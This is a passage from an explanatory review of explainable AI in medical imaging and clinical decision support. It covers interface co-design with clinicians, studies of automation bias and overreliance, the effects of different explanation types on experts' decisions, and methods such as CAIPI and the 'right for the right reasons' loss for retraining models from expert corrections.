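- Let the radiologist view the two images side by side or fade the heatmap in and out over the X-ray.
- Use blue tones for the heatmap, which radiologists find more familiar.
- Add a written explanation, with different versions for radiologists, other clinicians and patients.

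Participants also asked for 3D views, but a single X-ray contains no depth information to display. Some considered spoken explanations inclusive, while others thought they would overload the senses in a clinical setting.

The Aston team had built the diagnostic tool before designing its interface, so the workshop could improve how a heatmap looked but could not show whether it was faithful to the model. Developers need to test that before the workshop, or the experts may spend a day perfecting the display of a misleading explanation. A later paper from the project, *Human-Centered User Interface Design for Explainable AI in Chest Radiology* (Fouad, Hakobyan and colleagues, 2026), covers pneumonia on X-rays and COVID-19 on CT scans and lists 15 interface features. Participants in its evaluation workshop agreed that highlighting the AI's confidence would increase their trust and speed up diagnosis,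 but the workshop did not time any diagnoses.

In *From Insights to Interface*, practising ophthalmologists at a German clinic tested a prototype with suggestions they could edit. The researchers used think-aloud sessions, a standard usability questionnaire and a comparison of alternative versions. The doctors strongly preferred outputs they could interpret and edit, and the findings suggest that visual overlays and a choice of input methods made the work more efficient. The doctors' edits become corrective feedback only if the software saves them and the developers use them to change the model.

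### What experts ask for

Across these studies, experts want short reasons that help them decide what to do next. Seven of the 14 intensive-care participants asked for simple, concise explanations that they could open if they chose. Ten wanted data such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure. A senior nurse saw little value in an explanation that cited a patient's long stay in hospital, because staff already know that long stays carry risk. One HIV clinician said the risk score itself gave the same information as the patient's viral load (the amount of virus in the blood), and wanted "something to intervene on" instead.

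Feature attributions can mislead when they are used to meet this need. The same HIV clinician imagined a screen that attributed 15% of a patient's risk to homelessness, which would be a reason to ask a social worker about housing. That figure describes how homelessness affected the model's score. Finding the patient a home might not remove that share of the risk, because homelessness may partly stand in for other problems that a home would not solve. To recommend an action, the system needs evidence about the action's effects, which an explanation of the model's prediction does not provide.

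*Human-centered Explainable-AI* describes on-site tests in which control-room operators in copper mining and paper manufacturing also found attributions, or lists of important features, insufficient. They needed explanations suited to the person and the situation.

Many experts want an explanation mainly when the model contradicts them. One HIV clinician would open the explanation if the model rated a patient as high risk and the clinician's own estimate was lower, but probably not if the two agreed. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. Only three respondents said they would not trust a diagnosis from the model that contradicted their own. Most respondents would look for more information, and 26 respondents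 would study the model's explanation.

Experts also want to respond quickly. The mill's operators preferred to use selection boxes and drag items across the screen rather than type, although they kept a text field for cases that didn't fit. In the radiology survey, the ability to adjust the model's predictions was among the features respondents most often linked to both explainability and trust.

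Experts disagree about how much detail explanations should show. Some HIV clinicians wanted to know exactly how much each factor contributed, while another had no interest in the weights. Seniority matters too, but the studies differ on how. Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do, but only two of their 14 participants said experience affects the need for explanations, and only three were junior. In the radiology survey, senior radiologists selected the wider range of explanatory features. The sharpest split was over standard terminology, such as the numbered categories that radiologists use to report breast scans. Of the senior radiologists, 86% (about 12 people) wanted explanations in these terms, compared with none of the trainees.

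What people say they want can also be inconsistent. In the same survey, 42 of 46 respondents called explainability a prerequisite for trusting a model. Yet most said that a model without explanations could be part of their workflow if it consistently performed about as well as radiologists. They may have meant that they would tolerate such a model without trusting it, or they may have answered each question without thinking of the other. A questionnaire can't distinguish these possibilities, but asking respondents to think aloud while using a model without explanations might.

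Rahman and colleagues showed intensive-care clinicians explanations from two methods for the same correct alert. For one patient, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. The clinicians weren't very concerned, because they would examine the patient either way. That is reasonable for someone who only has to respond to an alert, but someone who corrects the model through its explanations would need to know which explanation was faithful to the model.

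### Design patterns and their drawbacks

Designers can draw on existing design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems, to respond to these wishes. Sheng and colleagues searched ten years of research and extracted 12 patterns from 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals. They then asked 12 health professionals when they would and wouldn't use each one. Six of the patterns directly concern explanation and response.

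| Pattern | What happens on the screen | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed prediction | The AI's answer appears after the expert has entered her own | It costs time in emergencies such as sepsis |
| Hidden explanation | The explanation opens when the expert clicks on it | Some explanations, such as saliency maps, may be simple enough to show at once |
| Attributions beside the data | Each value appears with its contribution, or a heatmap covers the scan | An overlay can be confusing, so the expert should be able to turn it off |
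| Patient against a group | The patient's value appears on a chart of comparable patients | A badly chosen group introduces bias |
| What-if analysis | The prediction changes when the expert alters a value | Changing one value alone can mislead |
| Background on request | Details of the model and its training data open on a click | The source of the training data may be important enough to show permanently |

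The first two patterns work well together. The radiologist records "no pneumonia", sees the model's answer, and opens the explanation if the two differ. This matches what experts ask for and lets her finish most cases quickly.

A radiologist who opens the explanation only when she disagrees with the model can miss mistakes they share. If both take an old scar for pneumonia, she has no reason to open the explanation and see that the model relied on the scar. She would also miss a model that reaches the right diagnosis from the label in the corner of the film. One remedy is to open the explanation automatically in a random sample of the cases where they agree. This would take little extra time and give her a chance to correct the model's reasoning when its answer is right but its reason is bad.

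Sheng and colleagues treated the published systems as examples of good practice and included only designs whose creators had explained their choices. Their patterns are therefore well-reasoned options, but a hospital still has to find out which ones improve its decisions.

### Does co-design lead to better decisions?

None of the projects described here shows that experts decide more accurately with a co-designed interface than with a standard one. The mill project did not measure the accuracy of operators' decisions. The Aston workshops collected preferences, and the ophthalmology findings concern efficiency and usability. Panigutti and colleagues studied decisions, but with the prototype they later redesigned.

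Ease of use does not make up for inaccuracy, and a pleasant interface can still give a clinician little reason to change a decision. The HIV clinicians rated their prototype 4.69 out of 5 for being easy to learn but 3.69 for meeting their needs. Their ratings varied most on the theme of explanations and decision support.

Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, found that radiologists' ability to detect lung nodules and masses on chest X-rays depended on how the interface presented the AI's output. The radiologists did not perform best with the interfaces they preferred. A workshop that selects features by preference could therefore choose an interface with which experts perform worse.

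A direct test would be fairly easy to design. The hospital could randomly assign radiologists to the co-designed screen or the standard one, and give both groups the same model and the same old films with known diagnoses. None of these radiologists should have helped with the design, since they might favour their own ideas. For each screen, the hospital would count how many of the model's errors the radiologists corrected and how many of its right answers they overturned.

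Small studies are still useful for finding problems. If a single clinician misreads the numbered visits on a chart, the designer has found a problem worth fixing. But designers can't use a small group to tell how common a problem is or to rule one out. Suppose one radiologist in ten would misread a colour scale. A random group of five has a 59% chance of including none of them (0.9⁵), and a group of 14 still has a 23% chance.

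### Whose views are missing

How researchers find participants for these projects can shape the design, since the participants are not a random sample. Rahman and colleagues started with current and former collaborators and asked them to suggest others. Such people may be unusually interested in AI, and all 14 participants saw its potential to help with clinical problems. The HIV study's sample was better in this respect because its participants did not generally see themselves as early users of new technology. One clinician called AI rushed and said that others were forcing it on clinicians, but would still consider a tool that ran alongside normal work for a time, which is useful to know before launch.

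People in different jobs also have different concerns. The HIV study included pharmacists, social workers and a case manager as well as doctors and nurses. Prescribers worried more about who had authority over decisions and who was liable for them, while support staff thought about coordinating care. Support staff also tended to trust AI more, so a workshop with only one of these groups would have given a misleading picture of the clinic staff's views.

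In radiology, the expert left out of the design may be the radiographer, who takes the X-ray. A radiographer would know that the label in the corner of the film comes from the portable machine, and could warn the developers about this spurious cue before they trained the model. *Creating a user friendly chest radiograph AI user interface* describes a design event for 14 people, including radiologists, radiographers, interaction designers, students and members of the public. A group this small has only a few people in each role, but it includes someone who can raise a problem like the label.

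Patients are often absent from this design work, even when the results are meant for them. Participants in the Aston workshop recommended simplified explanations for patients, and one HIV clinician thought patients had the greatest interest in seeing the risk information. Patients would have to test those explanations themselves, because clinicians can only guess what patients would understand.

When groups of experts want different things, Ketabi and colleagues recommend putting senior radiologists first because they have more experience and are more cautious about AI. That could leave trainees with a screen that suits them badly, even though they will also use it and may be less able to spot the model's errors. Reporting only the majority view would hide the conflict. For example, a panel of senior radiologists would probably make standard terminology the default, while a panel of trainees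 would never mention it. The hospital could make the terminology a setting that each user can change, then test both versions with both groups.

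## Choosing explanations that help experts catch the model's errors

After the hospital and its radiologists agree on a screen, they still have to choose the explanation it shows. Explanations barely improve decisions on average, but a particular explanation can do much better or worse. If the model mistakes an old scar for pneumonia, the choice of explanation can help the radiologist see the mistake or make it more convincing.

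### How often experts follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides an early measure of overreliance among specialists. In this experiment, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. They saw suggested categories, supposedly from an AI system, that were all correct for the first 10 mammograms but deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40.

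| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the damage, but neither experience nor the heatmap in the interface prevented it. The heatmap appears in the figures of the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

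The experiment probably overstates the problem in ordinary practice. Ten right suggestions in a row encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, which then failed on 30% of the mammograms. All the radiologists saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have read the same mammograms unaided. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Sánchez also reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening. Radiologists in such a programme can still rely too much on the AI, because they may find more cancers overall while missing the ones that the AI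 misses.

A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. On scans where the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 63.3% of unaided readings but in 23.3% of readings with the false flag. Very experienced readers gave it in 63.3% of readings both with and without the false flag. With 30 readings per group, this does not show that senior readers are safe from being misled by the AI, especially since the senior radiologists in the mammography experiment were not.

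### How explanations mislead

An explanation can make a model's answer look carefully considered. A red highlight on a lung X-ray suggests that the model found something there, and a radiologist may take this as a sign of competence before she checks whether the highlighted area shows pneumonia. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered the AI's input data so that its answers were right only half the time.

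Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used the ratings to study harmful switches, in which a participant drops a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency was directly linked with fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.26). But people who found the AI transparent also rated it as more competent and more responsible, and these two ratings together were linked with more harmful switches (0.43). Overall, perceived transparency was linked with more harmful switches (0.17). It was also linked with a similar increase in helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, which suggests that participants who found the AI transparent were more willing to follow it but no better at judging when they should.

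The experiment is better evidence of how explanations might mislead people than of how often they do. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes, which participants reported after making their decisions. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance in a sample of 200. Participants also had little at stake and no expertise in pricing cars.

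Another danger is that an explanation directs attention to whatever supports the advice. A red patch on the left lung gives the radiologist a reason to look there and less reason to look behind the heart. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI missed some cancers. In those cases, the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The AI's marks were advice rather than explanations, but a saliency map is likely to draw the eye in the same way.

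Experts may also read an explanation only to confirm a judgement they have already made. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes research by Naiseh and colleagues in which some physicians and pharmacists working in cancer care did this. Others misunderstood the explanations, or skipped them because they were long or seemed irrelevant.

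Finally, advice can shift responsibility for a decision to the AI, even when the expert has interpreted the case correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology trainees assessed breast images and recommended how to manage each patient, sometimes with a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category despite the wrong estimate, they still changed their management recommendation to follow it. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. The experiment did not test whether explanations make this worse, but the responsibility ratings in the car-price experiment suggest that they could.

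### Saliency maps and feature scores

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Saliency maps and other feature attributions appeared in 37 of them. Thirty-three of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias.

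Of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement. This count overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes comparisons between explained AI and no AI. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with both the prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the maps prompted were wrong.

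Two other low-risk studies were less encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately with added maps of the tumour's location than with the simplest AI display. In the other, 45 emergency department physicians saw heatmaps on COVID-19 X-rays during routine work and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. The second study can't show whether the heatmaps failed or the physicians ignored the AI altogether.

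These results measure overall accuracy, but what happens when the model is wrong matters more to a hospital. The largest experiment on this found in the review's search was *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. According to Ud Din and colleagues, heatmaps with or without numerical details did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to saliency maps when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

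A saliency map might not warn the radiologist because it shows which part of the image the model relied on, but not whether that part is good evidence. A red patch over a scar looks much like a red patch over pneumonia, so she still has to interpret the tissue under it. The map is more useful when the highlighted location is clearly irrelevant, as with the label in the corner of the film.

Marking the location may help people who don't know where to look. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the AI's advice came with annotations on the image. The 106 radiologists did not benefit significantly. The hospital might therefore show the maps to emergency doctors at night, when no radiologist is available, and leave them off by default for radiologists.

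For data in tables, a feature attribution is a list of scores showing how much each feature, such as a patient's age or breathing difficulty, contributed to a prediction. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Each prediction came with feature scores, a set of if-then rules and a Bayesian network, a diagram of the probabilities linking symptoms and outcomes. The clinicians liked the feature scores best because they were simple.

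On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half were wrong and they knew that some would be. They must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions (36 of 50), even if they accepted every right one. This looks like severe overreliance, but a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and another doctor could reasonably have chosen differently. The clinicians also always had explanations, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed less without them.

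### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation could expose the mistake about the scar. If removing only the scar from the image changes the model's answer from "pneumonia" to "normal", the radiologist can see that the model relied on the scar. The best study of counterfactuals in Ud Din and colleagues' review randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images or one of two kinds of saliency map. Counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not experts, and these results don't show that they caught more errors.

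Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a later experiment by the team that had worked with cancer specialists, in which 41 medical practitioners made decisions about chemotherapy. The practitioners found counterfactuals and similar cases easier to understand than other explanations. They accepted the AI's recommendations more often when given explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong recommendations.

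The evidence for showing similar cases is somewhat better. In a 16-reader experiment described in Ud Din and colleagues' review, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when similar cases replaced marks laid over the image, and specialists benefited most. The reviewers think that comparing cases makes clinicians deliberate, whereas they can look at a heatmap passively. This is plausible, but the gain and the study were both small.

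Not every example-based explanation had this effect. In a study of six clinicians, the system compared parts of each image with typical examples it had learned and showed scores for named features. The clinicians became more confident in the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result as evidence against feature attributions, although their table classifies the method as example-based. The evidence for example-based explanations is therefore more mixed than their summary suggests.

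The choice of cases may matter as much as the format. If the model has mistaken a scar for pneumonia, its closest matches might be unusual pneumonia films that resemble the scar, which would make the mistake look reasonable. Showing typical pneumonia films instead could help the radiologist notice how little her patient's film resembles them.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested this idea with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants did not know. The 98 participants rated whether the model had classified each digit correctly, on a scale from 1 to 5. Wrong classifications got an average rating of 2.49 from participants who saw typical examples and 2.83 from those who saw the nearest matches. Ratings for right classifications were almost identical (4.33 and 4.35). Typical examples therefore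 made people more suspicious of the model's errors without making them noticeably more suspicious of its correct answers. Radiologists already know what typical pneumonia looks like, so they may gain less from seeing typical examples.

### Written rationales

A written rationale can describe findings that a heatmap can't show, but its fluency may also persuade people who haven't checked it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT, tested this in a field experiment with 228 people who screened 48 early-stage innovations. According to a summary by the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 were experts and 156 were not. Some worked without AI, some saw only the AI's recommendations, and the rest saw a written rationale with each recommendation.

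*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports results from 3,002 decisions. Evaluators followed the AI's recommendations more often when they were given rationales, but they made no better decisions than evaluators who saw the recommendations alone. The rationales may also have led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional innovations with high potential. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. The result may not apply fully to diagnosis, because a later scan can confirm a diagnosis, while innovations have no right answer to confirm.

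In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was 80% accurate, and most combinations of people and AI did worse. Novices trusted the AI more than experts did, which made them more accurate overall, but they also accepted more of its errors. When a model is strong, a persuasive rationale can raise average accuracy while making experts less likely to catch the model's errors.

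### What experts prefer and what improves their decisions

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are much more favourable than the evidence on safety. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that directly measured trust reported an increase, and 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered the explanations useful. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice. Two of the six reported that they did, both using designs intended for that purpose.

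Even specialists can't reliably judge how well they understand AI output. One study tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of output and found that they often understood less than they thought. Preferences also vary too much for a small group to decide which explanations to use. Bergomi and colleagues had pairs of clinicians independently rate the same explanations, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods.

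Experts' complaints may be more informative than general satisfaction ratings, because they can point to specific faults for developers to check. Ten radiologists who read prostate scans complained that attribution maps marked the wrong places, and a companion study with ten radiologists found that such maps did not improve detection. Seven radiologists doing a similar task with interactive concept explanations reported better understanding and scored the scans more accurately. The groups were too small to establish that concept explanations are better than maps.

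### Whether more correct explanations lead to better understanding

More faithful saliency maps will not necessarily help the hospital's radiologists understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this connection in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a preregistered study, meaning that they published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They showed 200 online participants wavy lines and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each. The AI followed a simple hidden rule in which a peak in one part of the line meant class A and a valley meant class B. Other peaks and valleys were random.

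A heatmap marked the part of each line that decided its class. The researchers varied the share of the marked area that fell on the correct part, from 100% to 55%, with different participants at each level. Each participant practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each one, then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the right part | Average share of AI's answers predicted | People who could describe the rule |
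|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Explanations with 70% overlap were almost useless, and reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about two. Users may therefore not notice small improvements in faithfulness, while an explanation that falls below some threshold stops working for nearly everyone.

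Even perfect explanations helped only some people. In the 100% group, participants tended either to predict very well or to stay near chance, and most could not describe the rule. The heatmap showed where to look without identifying which feature mattered there, and the red patch on the X-ray has the same limitation. A radiologist's medical knowledge might fill this gap, but it might also lead her to assume that the model uses the same signs she does.

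Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their ability to predict the AI's output only when the explanations were fully correct. A hospital that asks its radiologists whether they understand the model would therefore get unreliable answers when the explanations contain errors. It would learn more by asking them to predict the model's output for a new X-ray.

### Countermeasures and their burdens

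Changing when and how the explanation appears may help more than changing its form. One option, called cognitive forcing, makes the expert think before she can accept the AI's advice. For example, the system can withhold the model's answer until a radiologist has recorded her own. It can also prompt her for a reason if she then changes her mind.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice does not stop people from abandoning it. In He, Bharos and Gadiraju's *To Err Is AI!* (2024), 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's advice and highlighted words. In the groups that later received training, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 64% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed. Participants in the car-price experiment also answered first, and on average each made 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones. Neither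 experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so neither can show how much worse people would have done without a first answer. Answering first adds a decision for every film, but it gives the hospital a record of each switch, from which it can later count how many right answers the radiologist abandoned after seeing the model's advice.

Another option is to show advice or explanations only on request, which requires an extra click from the radiologist but saves time on easy films. But asking for advice does not make people more critical of it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using difficult questions that they had made sure the AI would get wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but access to the AI almost eliminated their willingness to do so,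 whether they requested the advice or saw it automatically. Participants with AI access were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident.

People may also fail to request an explanation they need. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could see an AI's predictions of who would default. When their pay depended on borrowers repaying, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations, apparently in part to avoid learning that the AI penalised some groups. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these gave them new information and improved their decisions. This is another reason to show some explanations automatically.

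The system can also present evidence for and against a diagnosis. For the film with the scar, it might list the patch of opacity as evidence for pneumonia, and the patch's sharp edges and an identical mark on last year's film as evidence against it. The radiologist then has to weigh two cases instead of approving one. Ud Din and colleagues describe a test of this "judicial" design with ten clinicians, whose accuracy improved compared with a standard single prediction. Their trust also better matched whether the AI was right. Ten clinicians are too few to establish that the design works, but it is one of only two in the review that protected clinicians from wrong advice. The other showed similar cases instead of overlays. The judicial design gives the radiologist twice as much to read, and developers have to make sure the system doesn't pad the weaker side with invented reasons.

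Showing uncertainty requires much less reading. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues that compared several kinds of support. People recovered from the AI's errors 16.2% of the time when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% of the time when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. The differences among the four kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). In August 2026 the researchers replaced a title about a "persuasion paradox" with a more cautious one, and concluded that no single kind of support works best for every task.

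A probability helps only if it is well calibrated. Among films that the pneumonia model scores at 0.87, about 87% should show pneumonia. The developers need to check this on the hospital's own patients and recheck it when the patients or machines change. A calibrated score can still be of little use if it hardly differs between right and wrong answers, as with GPT-5-mini in the experiment on complementarity.

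Hospitals can also make people feel more accountable for the result. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants asked for the AI's advice less, followed it less and answered more accurately. However, they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Radiologists already have strong reasons to be right, so a bonus might add little. Matschak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a message such as "Final decision authority remains with you". This is easy to add, but users may soon stop reading it.

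Practice on known errors is more demanding. He and colleagues asked most of their participants to find faults in the AI's advice and highlighted words for eight hotel reviews. After each review, participants learned whether the advice was right and which faults they had missed. They found the exercise mentally demanding. Their accuracy fell from 67% before practice to 63% afterwards, and they became less willing to follow the AI when it was right. Comparisons that included an untrained group showed no significant differences, so the practice may not have caused the decline.

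The choice of practice cases could explain the disappointing result. The AI was wrong on half of them but on only 20% of the real tasks, and participants already underestimated its accuracy, so the practice may have deepened their distrust. If the hospital's radiologists practise on old films, the set could keep the model's true error rate. At 88% accuracy, 50 films would contain about six errors, which may be too few to reveal a pattern, so the radiologists would need several sessions. Alternatively, the hospital could include more errors and tell the radiologists it had done so.

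General instruction about AI is unlikely to replace this practice. Sánchez reviews a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, researchers tried to influence four groups' attitudes towards AI before they read mammograms, but the groups' results did not differ significantly. A radiologist probably gains more from seeing that a particular model mistakes old scars for pneumonia than from another warning that AI can be wrong.

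## Using experts' corrections of explanations to retrain the model

A radiologist who sees that a pneumonia model has mistaken an old scar for pneumonia can reject its answer, but the model will repeat the mistake unless it is retrained using her correction. Researchers have developed several ways to train models on such corrections. In nearly all their experiments, though, a program supplied the corrections instead of a person. The results therefore show what a model can learn from complete and accurate corrections, which a busy radiologist may not give.

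### Why a corrected diagnosis is not enough

The scar is the easier case because the model's diagnosis is wrong, so the model can learn from a corrected one. The portable machine's label in the corner of the film is harder because relying on it can lead the model to the right diagnosis. Training reduces the difference between the model's diagnoses and the recorded ones, so it changes little when they already almost match. If the radiologist confirms the diagnosis, she may even strengthen the reliance on the label that she would want to remove.

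Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built a dataset in which correct answers could not show which rule a program had learned. Each image was a grid of 25 coloured squares. An image was positive if its four corners had the same colour, or if the three middle squares in the top row all had different colours. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so a program could classify every image correctly by following either one.

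The researchers then simulated corrections that marked squares as irrelevant to one of the rules. These corrections moved one kind of classifier towards the intended rule, but another kind, which tends to spread its weight over many features, hardly responded because it could still learn both rules at once. Corrections to explanations can therefore fail if the model is a poor fit for the rule the expert has in mind.

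Hospital data are rarely so extreme. Some patients without pneumonia also have portable X-rays, and the model's wrong answers on those films would expose its mistake, but such films may be rare. By correcting the explanation, the radiologist can work on the problem using films the model got right.

### From editing weights to an interactive loop

EluciDebug, an email program built by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, dealt with this problem by letting users change the weight of each word directly. It was based on their work on explanatory debugging, which set out eight principles that Teso and colleagues also apply to later systems. Explanations should be faithful, reasonably complete, short enough to take in, and useful for making a correction. Corrections should be easy to reverse, should always count, and should have visible effects. The process should be iterative, so that users learn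 how the model behaves as they correct it. Some of these principles conflict, since a complete explanation of a complex model would overwhelm its reader. Teso and colleagues knew of no general method that satisfied them all.

A neural network has no single weight for the corner label that a radiologist could turn down. Teso and Kersting therefore proposed explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects the model's explanations and a program retrains the model to fit. Their method, CAIPI, follows these steps:

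1. Train a model on the cases that already have a diagnosis.
2. Select a new case, usually one on which the model is unsure.
3. Show the expert the case, the model's prediction and an explanation.
4. Collect the expert's correction.
5. Turn the correction into training material and retrain the model.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the expert's time runs out or the model is good enough.

In step 4 of CAIPI, the expert's feedback depends on the model's output. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the expert does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she corrects it. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts of the explanation that don't matter.

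The model's diagnosis was wrong in that case, so CAIPI would use only the radiologist's new diagnosis and ignore the outline she drew around the scar. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) kept this restriction in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* but suggested that future systems could also use corrections like her outline.

Step 2 could also miss many of the films where the model relies on the corner label, because the program looks for uncertain cases and the model may be very confident about these. The hospital could add a random sample of confident predictions. It might also hide the explanations during the first few rounds, as Teso and Kersting suggest, because a barely trained model can produce explanations bad enough to confuse the expert.

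### Adding counterexamples

CAIPI turns each correction into new training examples, which Teso and Kersting call counterexamples. Suppose the radiologist marks the corner label as irrelevant on a film with pneumonia. The program copies the film several times, changes only that corner in each copy, and records "pneumonia" as the diagnosis for each. One copy might have an empty corner and another a random patch of grey. If she marks two regions and the program makes five copies for each, the training set gains ten films.

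In a model that adds up weighted features, for example, a weight on the corner would give different scores to two copies that differ only in the corner. Both copies have the same diagnosis, so the difference wouldn't make either answer more accurate, and with enough copies, training pushes that weight towards zero. The method works with any type of model because it changes only the training data.

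The program has to choose the changes carefully. Teso and Kersting also allow it to replace the marked part with the same part of another case that has the same diagnosis. That would do little about the corner label, because most of the other pneumonia films would have one too, so it would be better to replace the label with an empty corner.

Researchers tested counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 small images of clothing in ten classes. They added a small grey patch to a corner of every image. In the training images, the patch's shade depended on the type of clothing, but in the test images it was random. Without counterexamples, a neural network classified 97% of the training images correctly but only 48% of the test images. One counterexample per training image raised the test result to 82%, three raised it to 85%, and five gave no further improvement.

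A program simulated these corrections, identifying the patch in every training image without error. A radiologist would probably correct only a small fraction of the hospital's films. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight in training when the corrections may be incomplete or wrong.

### Penalizing reliance on the marked region

The second method leaves the training cases as they are and changes the loss, the number that training makes as small as possible. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced this "right for the right reasons" loss in 2017:

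Loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *n* numbers the training cases, *k* the possible diagnoses, *j* the input features (such as pixels) and *i* the model's parameters. Σ means a sum over the letter beside it.
- yₙₖ is 1 if diagnosis *k* is right for case *n*, and 0 if it is not.
- ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to diagnosis *k* for case *n*, and log is the natural logarithm.
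- xₙⱼ is the value of feature *j* in case *n*.
- ∂/∂xₙⱼ is the input gradient, the rate at which the quantity after it changes as that feature changes.
- Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert marked feature *j* of case *n* as irrelevant, and 0 if she did not.
- θᵢ is one of the model's parameters, such as a weight.
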